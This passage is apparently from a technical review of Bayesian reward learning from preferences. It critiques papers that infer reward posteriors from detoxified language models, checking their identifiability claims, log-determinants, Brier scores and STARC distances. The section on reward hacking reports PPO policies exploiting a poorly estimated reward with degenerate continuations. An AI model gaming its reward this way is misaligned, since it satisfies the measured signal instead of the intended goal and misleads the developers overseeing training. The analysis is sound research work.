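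The mean-field Gaussian's false certainty makes it update too little when better data arrive. Suppose a sixth round is the first to compare responses with one more fact against responses with 100 more words. Treat this round as a measurement of the difference between the weights, with a value of 1 and a precision of 25. The full Gaussian starts the round with a precision of 0.5 on the difference, and its estimate moves to $25/25.5=0.98$. The mean-field Gaussian starts with a precision of 50.5, and its estimate moves only to $25/75.5=0.33$. Its extra precision comes from earlier comparisons that carried no information about the difference.

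The mean-field Gaussian is underconfident about the sum of the weights, even though it can be overconfident about other quantities. After one round, the data and the prior together determine the sum with a precision of 20.5, but the Gaussian gives it a precision of only 10.5. When the Gaussian becomes the prior for the next round, the earlier comparisons therefore have about half the influence they should, and the estimate leans towards the latest batch.

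Storing the full covariance matrix avoids both errors and is practical when the reward head is linear. With 4,096 features, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which is very small compared with the language model that computes the features. Zhu and Kuruoğlu (2024), in *On Sequential Maximum a Posteriori Inference for Continual Learning*, tested this approach on image classification. They used a fixed pretrained feature extractor and carried forward an accurate full quadratic approximation of the earlier loss. In many cases this performed about as well as training on all the data together. Their method does not scale to large networks because the matrix grows with the square of the number of weights.

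### Accumulated error in neural networks

A posterior over all the weights of a neural network is much harder to store because it has many separate peaks, and a Gaussian can cover only one. Kessler and colleagues asked whether a better approximation would solve the problem in continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and loses access to the data from earlier ones.

Earlier methods had shown little promise. One test divides MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, into five tasks with two digits each. Variational continual learning, which passes a mean-field Gaussian from task to task, was barely better than plain gradient descent at preserving performance on the early tasks. It did better with a separate output layer for each task, although Bayes' rule doesn't require one.

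Kessler and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the true posterior if run for long enough, to rule out the crude Gaussian as a possible cause of forgetting. Their test problem was very small, with five classification tasks on points in a plane and a two-layer network with ten hidden units. After each task, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task. A network trained on all five tasks at once classified every test point correctly, so a good joint posterior existed. The sequentially trained network still forgot the earlier tasks, and it did worse than variational continual learning with separate output layers.

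The weak step was turning samples into a density, not the sampling itself, since Kessler and colleagues checked that their chains had converged. The mixture described the current task well but put almost no probability on regions of weight space that the next task needed. Later data can hardly restore a region once the prior has excluded it. Normalising flows, a more flexible kind of density model, were too unstable to use as priors.

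Kessler and colleagues conclude that one should not pass posteriors over network weights from task to task. They instead represent each class by a Gaussian in the space of the network's features, update those few parameters exactly, and keep 200 old examples per task. When the digits were divided among tasks and the network had to name a digit without knowing its task, this method reached 93.7% accuracy. Variational continual learning reached 33.0%, or 53.0% when it could also revisit stored examples.

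A linear reward head on frozen features is an easier case than these networks. Its log posterior is concave, with a single peak, so a full-covariance Gaussian can approximate it fairly closely. Five parts of one preference dataset are also much more alike than five classification tasks, so there is less to forget. The failures are more relevant to iterated fine-tuning of a whole reward network, where every round brings responses from a new policy. A developer who can keep the old comparisons has good reason to keep them and refit on all the data, because errors in that refit do not carry into the next prior.

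### PreferenceEKF

Updating only a few directions in weight space is a middle option between updating a linear head and updating a whole network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) does this with PreferenceEKF, which learns rewards for simulated robots from comparisons of short behaviour clips and processes one label at a time.

The reward network has two hidden layers of 64 units. PreferenceEKF writes its weights as

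$$
\theta=Az+\theta_*,
$$

where $z$ has 200 components and only $z$ is uncertain. To find $A$ and $\theta_*$, Zhou and Biyik train the full network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 gradient steps. The final weights become $\theta_*$. They discard the first 20 steps, keep every other set of weights from the rest, and extract the main directions of variation by singular value decomposition. The posterior over $z$ starts as a Gaussian with mean zero and a variance of 0.07 in every direction.

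Each new label then triggers one step of an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a hidden state from noisy measurements. Here the hidden state is $z$ and the measurement is the label $y$, which is 1 or 0. The filter first widens the posterior a little, from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma'=\Sigma+U$, with $U=0.0001\,I$. It then approximates the predicted preference $p$ by a straight line around the current mean. If $g$ is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to $z$, the slope is $h=p(1-p)\,g$, and the update is

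$$
K=\frac{\Sigma' h}{h^\top\Sigma' h+V},\qquad m_{\mathrm{new}}=m+K\,(y-p),\qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{new}}=\Sigma'-K\,h^\top\Sigma',
$$

where $V=0.07$ is the assumed variance of the measurement noise. The gain $K$ sets how far the mean moves in response to a surprising label. Zhou and Biyik repeat the straight-line approximation five times for each label, around successively better estimates of the mean.

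Inverting the last equation shows how the filter compares with the Laplace update:

$$
\Sigma_{\mathrm{new}}^{-1}=(\Sigma+U)^{-1}+\frac{p^2(1-p)^2}{V}\,g\,g^\top .
$$

The added precision is again never negative and greatest at $p=0.5$. The two updates would add the same amount if $V$ were equal to $p(1-p)$, the actual variance of a label. Because $V$ stays at 0.07, the filter adds at least 3.6 times as much precision as the Laplace update when $p=0.5$, so it treats an even comparison as much more informative than the Bradley-Terry model implies.

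PreferenceEKF is the only method discussed so far whose stored Gaussian can widen between labels, but the widening comes from the noise $U$ that the filter adds at every step, not from the labels. If no comparison gives information about a direction, the variance in that direction rises from 0.070 to 0.076 over 60 labels. Zhou and Biyik added this noise to prevent overfitting and found that much larger values stopped the model from learning. Another weakness is that the uncertainty is confined to 200 directions, although the layer between the hidden units alone has 4,096 weights. Outside those directions, the posterior variance is zero and no label can change it.

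The experiments covered 12 datasets from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour for training policies, with tasks including simulated running, pen twirling with a robotic hand and maze navigation. Labels came from the true reward with Bradley-Terry noise, which made 5% to 15% of them favour the worse clip. After the initial eight comparisons, each method received 60 more from a pool of 150,000, chosen either at random or for their expected information. Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four methods that reprocessed all the data after every label: an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer.

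The area under the curve of test log-likelihood over the 60 labels, normalised to make runs comparable, summarises how quickly each method learned. When the comparisons were chosen rather than random, PreferenceEKF's area was larger than the ensemble's by 0.05, the Laplace approximation's by 0.21 and dropout's by 0.25, all with $p<0.001$. Its lead over last-layer sampling was only 0.01 ($p=0.064$). Choosing the comparisons increased PreferenceEKF's area by only 0.01 over random selection ($p=0.077$), compared with 0.12 for the ensemble.

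PreferenceEKF's clearest advantage was speed. With chosen comparisons, it took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for last-layer sampling, and it was about five times faster than the ensemble. When Zhou and Biyik limited the other methods' training to the same computing budget, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation no longer converged.

PreferenceEKF's lead over ensembles depended partly on ensemble size. In a smaller experiment with three seeds, five samples from its posterior gave a final log-likelihood of −0.22, or a typical probability of 80% for the label that occurred, while an ensemble of five reached −0.52, or 60%. An ensemble of 100 reached −0.31, or 73%, and 100 posterior samples reached −0.26, or 77%. Zhou and Biyik tested calibration on one task, where PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error and the second-lowest Brier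 score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities).

These results show that a posterior can be updated 60 times and still predict as well as models refitted on all the data. They don't establish that sequential updating extracts more from the labels than a pooled refit, because the competing methods used other parts of the network, other priors and other approximations. PreferenceEKF also often started ahead, before the 60 labels arrived, which raises its area under the curve. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the competing methods had overfitted the eight initial comparisons. A pooled refit in the same 200 directions, with the same prior, would separate the effect of updating in steps from the effect of the subspace.

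The method's better predictions did not lead to better policies. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the recorded behaviour using each method's learned reward, and these policies all performed similarly, either as well as a policy trained on the true reward or slightly worse. With labels from crowd workers, no method predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the workers, which a posterior with a single peak cannot represent. They leave open whether the method would work for reward models as large as language models.

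### Contraction onto the wrong answer

A posterior carried between rounds without loss can still settle on a wrong reward, although in theory it should settle on the right one when the model is correct. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem states that, under a correct model and with enough data, the posterior becomes a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a width that matches the estimate's actual sampling error. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves a version for models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameters, such as a linear Bradley-Terry reward. The proof requires the average curvature to be positive in every direction. If the comparisons never separate facts from length, this condition fails, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the difference between those two weights.

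Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show that when no parameter value reproduces the true probabilities, the posterior still concentrates on the parameter values whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that the mean-field variational posterior centres on the same values.

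In the earlier example, annotators compare responses A, B and C, and half of the annotators are indifferent. After 1,000 comparisons of neighbouring responses, the fitted step is 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The 95% range, from 0.84 to 1.12, excludes both the annotators' average step of 1.5 and the step of 0.55 that fits comparisons of A with C.

A misspecified posterior can have the wrong width as well as the wrong centre. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that such a posterior still approaches a Gaussian, but that its width comes from the curvature of the model and not from the true sampling error. In their simplest example, the model sets the variance of the measurements to 1, but the true variance is $\sigma^2$. The posterior's interval for the mean then has a half-width proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, when it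 should be proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If $\sigma$ is large, the interval almost never contains the true mean, however many measurements there are.

Preference labels can produce the same error when each annotator supplies many. Suppose every annotator in the example labels 20 pairs. Labels from one person are correlated, because that person either cares about the steps or does not. The Bradley-Terry likelihood treats them as independent, so the correct standard deviation for the estimate of 0.98 is about 2.4 times the posterior standard deviation.

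If preferences change between rounds, the updated estimate is a compromise that describes neither round. Kessler and colleagues illustrate this with exact updates to the mean of a Gaussian, using observations centred on −1 and then observations centred on 1. The estimate ends near 0 with 110 observations of each kind, and near 0.8 with 20 of the first and 200 of the second. The posterior variance does not depend on the observed values, so the posterior narrows just as it would have if nothing had changed.

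This kind of conflict shows up as an unusually large movement of the mean. If the model is correct, the variance before an update equals the expected variance afterwards plus the variance of the new mean, so the mean should typically move by about the square root of the fall in variance. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons of neighbouring responses are followed by 1,000 comparisons of A with C. With a stored Gaussian, the standard deviation falls from 0.071 to 0.034, which looks like steady progress. A typical movement would be about 0.06, but the estimate drops from 0.98 to 0.64, more than five times as far. This check can detect disagreement between rounds, but it misses an error that every round shares. If all the rounds compare only neighbouring responses, the estimate stays near 0.98 and the check does not flag the error.

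## A test of one round against five rounds of updating

Updating a stored Gaussian narrows it whatever the labels are, so narrowing alone cannot show that a reward is better identified. Bou and colleagues nevertheless infer better identification from narrowing in an experiment with language models, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Their posterior was much narrower after five rounds of updating than after one, while accuracy on comparisons was about the same. They write that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability in the reward space". The experiment changed more than the number of rounds, which affects what one can conclude from it.

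The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL looks for a reward that would explain a policy's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that scores well on a given reward. Bou and colleagues want to use it for auditing. An auditor who has a fine-tuned model, but not the reward used to train it, could infer the reward and check what the training encouraged. They argue that a single best estimate is unsafe for this purpose because it hides how many other rewards would explain the same outputs.

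### From two policies to a reward posterior

Bou and colleagues trained their own "expert" policies so that they could check the inferred reward against a known true one. The true reward was the negative of a RoBERTa classifier's toxicity score, and they used PPO with a KL penalty to turn each baseline model into a less toxic expert. The baseline and expert then each generated continuations of roughly 20 tokens for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 99,000 text openings. In every pair, the expert's continuation counts as the preferred one.

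The reward for a continuation $o$ is $\theta^\top\phi(o)$. The features $\phi(o)$ are a frozen language model's hidden states, averaged over the text and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data. The prior over $\theta$ is a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight, and the approximate posterior is a mean-field Gaussian. An optimiser adjusts the posterior's means and variances for 3,000 steps, using 256 pairs per step. For sequential updating, Bou and colleagues ran 3,000 steps on each of the five parts of the data. They then trained the baseline model again with PPO, this time using the posterior mean as the reward.

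The label on a pair depends on which policy wrote each continuation, not on which continuation is less toxic. On a set of high-risk prompts, the baselines wrote toxic continuations only 12% to 26% of the time. If the pairs resemble those prompts, about three quarters or more of them compare the expert's text with a harmless baseline text. Even if the learned reward ranks every pair with a toxic baseline text correctly, it must still prefer the expert's text in about two thirds of the other pairs to reach 75% accuracy overall. Small differences in toxicity may explain some of those preferences, but the reward can also learn any other trait that distinguishes the expert's text.

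### The reported results

The main comparison uses Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.7597 | 0.7524 |
| Brier score on pairs | 0.0525 | 0.0528 |
| Calibration error on pairs | 0.0448 | 0.0425 |
| F1 on single texts | 0.7356 | 0.7508 |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.7954 | 0.8323 |
| Brier score on single texts | 0.1904 | 0.1730 |
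| Calibration error on single texts | 0.102 | 0.0936 |
| Mutual information on single texts | 0.1272 | 0.0683 |
| Log-determinant of the covariance | −196 | −897 |

In the single-text rows, the learned reward is used as a toxicity detector. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the detector flags. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen non-toxic text gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen toxic one.

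Accuracy on pairs fell by 0.7 percentage points, which is probably noise. Bou and colleagues do not report the number of test pairs or the spread across repeated fits. If there were 2,000 test pairs and the two reward models disagreed on a tenth of them, this drop would be about one standard error.

The AUROC rose by 3.7 points, which is the best evidence in the table that the five-round reward is closer to the true one. Bou and colleagues score each text by the posterior mean, so the AUROC depends on the estimated weights and not on the width of the posterior. It is also measured against toxicity itself, while the pair labels only identify the expert. The lower mutual information is weaker evidence, because a narrower posterior usually reduces it whether or not the weights are right.

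Bou and colleagues also fitted five-round posteriors for Llama-3.1-8B and for a second task, in which a reward model trained to score helpfulness replaces the toxicity classifier.

| Task and model | Accuracy on pairs | AUROC on single texts | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1B | 0.7524 | 0.832 | −897 |
| Toxicity, 8B | 0.773 | 0.916 | −1285 |
| Helpfulness, 1B | 0.725 | 0.70 | −778 |
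| Helpfulness, 8B | 0.729 | 0.70 | −1184 |

Bou and colleagues compare one round with five only for the 1B model on the toxicity task, so the claim about repeated updating rests on that single comparison. The method clearly works for more than toxicity, although using the larger model hardly improved helpfulness.

### Data and optimisation in the two fits

Bou and colleagues do not say whether the single-round fit used all the pairs or only a fifth of them, and the clues conflict.

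The single-round fit seems to have used all of the data. Their single-round algorithm takes the whole dataset as input, and they mention the five-way split only for sequential updating. They also report that accuracy on pairs rises from round to round, but the single-round fit in the table was slightly more accurate than the five-round fit. That would be odd if the single-round fit were just the first of the five rounds.

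But when they discuss reward hacking, they use "single-round inference" for the posterior after round 1, which had seen a fifth of the pairs. The size of the contraction fits this reading too. Assume that the prior variance was 1, so that the log-determinant started at zero, and that there were 2,048 features, the usual size of a hidden state in Llama-3.2-1B. Bou and colleagues give neither number. A log-determinant of −196 then corresponds to a typical variance of

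$$
e^{-196/2048}=0.91,
$$

or a precision of 1.10, to which the data contributed 0.10. Five times as much data of the same kind would contribute about 0.50 and bring the log-determinant to

$$
-2048\times\ln 1.50\approx-830 .
$$

The reported value is −897.

The extra optimisation steps could also explain the contraction. With the settings Bou and colleagues describe, the single-round fit ran for 3,000 steps and the five-round fit for 15,000. If the variances were still falling after 3,000 steps and kept falling at the same rate, the log-determinant would end near −980. The reported value lies between the two predictions, so it is unclear from this value whether the extra data or the extra steps caused the contraction.

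Under either explanation, the gap is not evidence that updating in steps helps. If the single-round fit used only a fifth of the pairs, the table compares a small dataset with a large one. If it used all of them, exact inference would have given the same posterior in both cases, and a converged mean-field fit would have given nearly the same variances. The gap would then come mostly from optimisation, though part of it could come from the old curvature that a stored Gaussian keeps, which would be an error rather than a gain.

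A better comparison would run both fits on every pair for 15,000 steps, with several random seeds each. A third fit, on a fifth of the pairs for 15,000 steps, would show how much the amount of data matters.

### The size of the contraction

A fall in the log-determinant from −196 to −897 looks enormous, but it is a sum over all the weights. With 2,048 weights, the typical variance after five rounds is

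$$
e^{-701/2048}=0.71
$$

times the variance after one round. The typical standard deviation is therefore only about 16% smaller.

The same calculation reverses the comparison between model sizes. Bou and colleagues take the 8B model's lower log-determinant as a sign that rewards become more identifiable as models grow. But hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B usually have 4,096 dimensions, so its log-determinant adds up twice as many terms as the smaller model's.

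| Task and model | Assumed number of weights | Log-determinant per weight | Typical variance of a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1B, one round | 2,048 | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| Toxicity, 1B, five rounds | 2,048 | −0.44 | 0.65 |
| Toxicity, 8B, five rounds | 4,096 | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| Helpfulness, 1B, five rounds | 2,048 | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| Helpfulness, 8B, five rounds | 4,096 | −0.29 | 0.75 |

On both tasks, the typical weight is more uncertain in the larger model. The larger model still has a much higher AUROC on toxicity, so the greater uncertainty does not make it worse. The difference only means that log-determinants of different dimensions are not comparable.

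If the prior variance was 1, a typical weight in the five-round 1B posterior also keeps about 80% of its prior standard deviation. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that updating eliminated non-identifiability.

The average could hide a more favourable pattern. A fall of 701 in the log-determinant could mean that every variance shrank by 29%, or that 100 variances shrank to about a thousandth of their size and the other 1,948 did not change. In the second case, those 100 might belong to the weights that matter for toxicity. Telling the two cases apart would require the variances of reward differences between particular texts, including texts that a trained policy later writes, though a mean-field posterior can misstate those variances too.

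### Reward hacking after the first round

Bou and colleagues' strongest practical argument comes from the policies they trained. PPO led to reward hacking when it used the posterior from round 1. By the end of training, the policy continued one angry prompt with "Edit. And" and another with "Mcument?)", which contain no insults but are useless as text. Training was also unstable, and the final toxicity was worse than in later rounds. Policies trained with the posteriors from rounds 2 to 5 wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as far as under the true reward. The toxicity curves are averages of five runs.

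This is useful evidence because it tests the reward the way a developer would use it, and it shows that the later rewards were better training signals.

It does not show that the narrower posterior made them better. PPO used only the posterior mean,

$$
\hat R(o)=\mu_k^\top\phi(o),
$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean after round $k$. The variances do not appear in this formula. Two posteriors with the same mean would train the same policy even if one were a thousand times wider. The hacking in round 1 must therefore have come from errors in $\mu_1$, and $\mu_1$ was the estimate with the least data and the fewest optimisation steps. By the end of round 2, both had doubled. More data alone would normally improve the mean, with or without a posterior.

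Fitting a reward to all the pairs at once would distinguish between these explanations, but Bou and colleagues report no PPO run with such a reward. They ran PPO with the posteriors from each of the five rounds and with the true reward. If a policy trained on the pooled fit also wrote fluent text, splitting the data would have been unnecessary. If it degenerated as the round-1 policy did, despite equally long optimisation, the effect of the split would be worth investigating.

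The evidence on text quality is also limited. Bou and colleagues measured toxicity, reward and KL divergence, but relied on samples to assess coherence. The published samples use the same two prompts in each round. The later samples are much better than the fragments from round 1, although in one from round 4, a sentence about a "social innovation" turns into remarks on love and a game.

### Calibration figures that do not fit together

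Bou and colleagues also cite calibration as evidence that the inferred reward is reliable. But the reported Brier scores are too low for the reported accuracy. When a prediction is wrong, the model has given the true outcome a probability of at most 0.5, so the pair adds at least 0.25 to the squared errors that the Brier score averages. The single-round fit was wrong on 24.03% of pairs. Its Brier score must therefore be at least

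$$
0.2403\times0.25=0.060,
$$

even if every correct prediction was made with complete certainty. The reported score is 0.0525. For the five-round fit, the minimum is 0.062 and the reported score 0.0528. The 8B toxicity result and both helpfulness results also fall below their minimums.

The minimum Brier score is higher for a well-calibrated model. If the model gives the less likely outcome a probability $m$, its expected squared error is $m(1-m)$, which is at least $m/2$ because $m$ is at most 0.5. A calibrated model that is wrong 24% of the time has an average $m$ of 0.24, so its Brier score is at least 0.12.

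The accuracy and the Brier score therefore cannot both describe the same probabilities and labels. One possible reason is that Bou and colleagues apply Platt scaling before measuring calibration. This method fits a logistic curve from the model's scores to the observed labels. If the expert's text always comes first in a pair, the correct label is always 1. The fitted curve can then push every probability towards 1, which gives a low Brier score without ranking the pairs any better. Another possibility is that the targets were probabilities derived from the true reward rather than 0 or 1. In either case, the pairwise scores are weak evidence of how well the posterior represents uncertainty.

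The single-text scores don't have this contradiction, and they improved slightly with five rounds. The link between calibration and model size is less consistent than Bou and colleagues suggest. From the 1B to the 8B model, calibration error on single texts fell from 0.094 to 0.052 in the toxicity task but rose from 0.056 to 0.071 in the helpfulness task. On pairs, it rose slightly in both.

### Variance and distance from the training data

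An auditor who relies on a posterior needs its uncertainty to grow on unfamiliar inputs. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and its Mahalanobis distance from the training data, a measure that accounts for the spread of the features. They conclude that the model reliably flags inputs whose reward cannot be trusted.

Much of this correlation may follow from the formula for the variance. With a mean-field posterior,

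$$
\mathrm{Var}[R(o)]=\sum_j s_j^2\,\phi_j(o)^2 ,
$$

where $s_j^2$ is the variance of weight $j$. The features already have mean 0 and variance 1. If the Mahalanobis distance ignores covariances between features, its square is simply

$$
D^2(o)=\sum_j \phi_j(o)^2 .
$$

An untrained posterior would pass this test perfectly. Before any comparisons arrive, all the $s_j^2$ are equal, so the variance is a constant times $D^2$ and the correlation between the two is exactly 1.

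Training makes the variances unequal and lowers the correlation. If the features vary independently and have equally heavy tails, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the $s_j^2$ divided by their mean. A correlation of 0.989 corresponds to $c=0.15$, a fairly modest difference between weights. The correlation with $D$ itself is nearly the same when distances do not vary much.

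Bou and colleagues do not state which version of the distance they used. If they used the full covariance matrix, the two quantities would not match automatically, and a correlation of 0.989 would be more surprising. Even then, it would show that variance grows with distance, not that the reward had become better identified. That growth is still useful, since an ensemble's variance can stay low far from its data.

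In a second test, closer to practice, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the resulting texts using different signals. The probability of toxicity gave an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. The posterior mean reward gave 0.63 to 0.71, and the variance of the reward 0.86 to 0.88. So the variance contains information that the mean does not. But the comparison omits an obvious alternative, the squared length of the feature vector, which requires no reward model and might detect the keywords equally well.

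Bou and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. A linear reward on frozen features may be too simple for complex behaviour, and weak features can hide a task's structure. They used a classifier instead of human judgement, and their models were small and medium-sized. They suggest using richer reward functions, using priors that favour a few important features, and choosing new data according to the posterior's uncertainty.

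### Many rewards from one training run

Bou and colleagues' approach grew out of earlier work by the same group at Imperial College London. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered rewards from detoxified Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They trained a linear layer on a frozen language model to give non-toxic texts higher scores than toxic ones, and did not use a posterior. Let $x$ be the reward of the non-toxic text minus that of the toxic one. The loss on a pair is $-x$ when the non-toxic text scores higher and $-2x$ when the toxic text does, so wrong rankings have twice the weight of correct ones.

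The recovered rewards classified texts with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. They also worked for further training. On RealToxicityPrompts, the original detoxification had reduced the smaller model's rate of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training with the recovered reward reduced it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original training had only reduced the rate from 23.7% to 22.2%, and training with the recovered reward resulted in 22.3%.

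Joselowitz and colleagues kept the reward model from each of 60 training epochs and compared them. Eight had F1 scores above 0.80 but rewarded texts quite differently. Some strongly penalised toxic texts, while others mainly gave high rewards to non-toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because each model could reflect a different human preference, and a developer could choose the most suitable one or combine several.

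The variety probably has a simpler source, which is that the loss as stated determines neither the scale nor the zero point of the reward. Doubling all the weights doubles every $x$ and therefore the loss, so once the total loss is negative, scaling up the weights always lowers it further. The bias of the linear layer cancels from $x$, so changing it shifts the reward without affecting the loss. Sixty snapshots of one run can therefore differ in scale and zero point without representing different preferences. They are also not samples from a posterior, because how often a reward appears among them depends on the path of the optimiser.

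Joselowitz and colleagues suggest reducing the ambiguity by limiting the range of the rewards. This would largely set the scale of the rewards, which trades off against the strength of the KL penalty anyway, but it would not separate two features that always occur together in the data, such as facts and length in the earlier example.

### Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to narrow the set of rewards by focusing on difficult pairs. Their method treats a pair as a failure if the reward model ranks it wrongly or gives the two texts nearly equal scores. When toxicity labels are available, the method can also use them to find texts that the model misclassifies. They train a second reward component only on the failures and add its output to the main reward. The training loss requires a larger margin on failures or gives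 them more weight, and this emphasis decreases during training.

Patel and colleagues present a theorem that the stricter requirements shrink the set of acceptable rewards, and they infer that the method reduces non-identifiability. For larger margins the proof holds, but the conclusion does not follow for differences that matter. Suppose a linear reward with weights $\theta$ meets the ordinary requirement on every pair,

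$$
\theta^\top\Delta\phi_i\ge M .
$$

If the required margin on the failures rises from $M$ to $M_{\mathrm{fail}}$, any weights $\theta$ that met the old requirement can be scaled to $(M_{\mathrm{fail}}/M)\,\theta$. The scaled weights meet the new requirement on every pair and rank all texts exactly as before. Every ranking that was acceptable before is therefore still acceptable, and the higher margin excludes only the smaller-scale versions of some rewards.

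The second half of the theorem concerns the set of rewards whose loss is below a fixed threshold. Giving failures more weight raises the loss, so fewer rewards stay below the threshold. But doubling the loss on every pair would also shrink this set, without adding any information. A smaller set is not necessarily better, because the rewards that drop out may be closer to the truth than those that remain.

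The theorem also covers a third option, which divides the reward differences on failures by a lower temperature. The proof for this option is wrong because it assumes that a lower temperature always raises the loss. A lower temperature reduces the loss on a correctly ranked pair, and failures can include such pairs when the two scores are close. For example, with a reward difference of 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.13.

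The experiments are more informative than the theorem because they compare the recovered reward with the true one. Patel and colleagues collected 20,000 pairs for each of four small language models. To compute the STARC distance between the two rewards, they subtracted the mean from each set of scores, rescaled both sets to the same total size, and added up the absolute differences. The distance is zero when the recovered scores match the true ones up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. The results for Pythia-410M were as follows.

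| Training objective | Source of failures | F1 | AUROC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | none (standard IRL) | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum margin | toxicity labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum margin | small reward margins | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | none (standard IRL) | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy | toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
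| Maximum entropy | small reward margins | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The maximum-entropy version with small margins was the best classifier, but its scores were further from the true reward than those of either standard method. If the scores were Gaussian, its distance of 0.822 would mean a correlation of about 0.66 with the true reward, compared with 0.75 for standard maximum-entropy IRL and 0.80 for the version with toxicity labels.

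In their text, Patel and colleagues state the opposite, that the version without labels had the smallest distance, up to 24% below the standard methods. The only difference of that size in their table is an increase, from 0.686 to 0.850. They also report less variation between random seeds, but STARC distance varied more in all four failure-aware versions than in the standard ones.

The two versions that came closer to the true reward also had toxicity labels for individual texts. Their improvement suggests that new labels can reduce ambiguity, which is less surprising than the claim that emphasising old pairs can do so.

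Patel and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the mix of pairs. As the share of pairs with a toxic baseline text rose, the recovered rewards came closer to the true one. With few such pairs, all the methods did badly, and the failure-aware method was sometimes slightly worse than standard IRL. The mix also matters for Bou and colleagues' data, where the baseline text is often harmless. More rounds with the same mix would add precision, but a different mix might give the reward model more information about toxicity.

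The failure-aware reward did help in further training. When Patel and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, its rate of toxic output ended at about 6% with the failure-aware reward, 9% with standard IRL and 4% with the true reward. They do not say which version of the failure-aware reward they used, and the distances above come from a different language model, so it is unclear whether the improvement over standard IRL came from a more faithful reward.

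In *IR³*, a later paper, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim. They train a reward model to pick out one response from an aligned policy among several from its baseline. Because different rewards can lead to the same policy, they look for a reward that explains how the policy changed rather than the exact reward used in training. The recovered reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true one in all their set-ups, and policies trained on it won close to half of their comparisons with the original aligned policies. Such checks against a known reward are more relevant to identifiability than the volume of a posterior.

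### Whether accuracy and identifiability trade off

The fall in accuracy is small enough to be noise, and the log-determinant fell by a large amount but does not measure identifiability. The experiment therefore does not show that a reward model must give up some predictive accuracy to become better identified, and Bou and colleagues do not claim this.

Patel and colleagues' results come closer to showing a trade-off, because they include the distance to the true reward. When their method looked for failures by small margins, classification improved but the distance grew. When it used toxicity labels, AUROC improved and the distance shrank, so both can improve together with the right additional information.

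There is also no general reason to expect accuracy and identification to conflict. Labels on pairs that separate two previously confounded features make the reward better identified, raise accuracy on that kind of pair, and leave accuracy on the old kind roughly unchanged. In the facts-and-length example, reward A and reward B were equally accurate on the original comparisons, so learning that A is correct would not reduce accuracy on them. A conflict can arise when the reward model is too simple to fit both kinds of pair, as a linear reward on frozen features may be. An experiment to demonstrate a conflict would have to vary either the data or the method while holding the other fixed, and measure both accuracy and distance to a known reward across several seeds.

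## What policy optimisation does to reward uncertainty

Training a policy on a learned reward does not change the reward posterior, because only labels can change it and policy optimisation produces none. But the trained policy generates different responses, and the old comparisons may contain much less information about them.

A linear reward with two weights shows the effect. Suppose the comparisons so far varied the first feature often and the second rarely, so that the posterior variances are 0.01 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no covariance. If a response's features differ from those of a fixed reference response by $\Delta\phi$, the variance of the reward difference is

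$$
\mathrm{Var}(\Delta r)=0.01\,\Delta\phi_1^2+1\cdot\Delta\phi_2^2 .
$$

Before training, a typical response has $\Delta\phi=(1,\,0.1)$. Training then raises the second feature until $\Delta\phi=(1,1)$.

| Stage | Variances of the two weights | $\Delta\phi$ | Variance of the reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.01 and 1 | (1, 0.1) | 0.02 |
| After optimisation | 0.01 and 1 | (1, 1) | 1.01 |
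| After new labels | 0.01 and 0.01 | (1, 1) | 0.02 |

Optimisation makes the reward variance about fifty times larger, but the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, the usual measure of contraction, stays at −4.6 and does not reflect the increase. New labels then bring the variance back to 0.02. Cutting the second weight's variance from 1 to 0.01 takes about 400 near-even comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in the second feature and match in the first.

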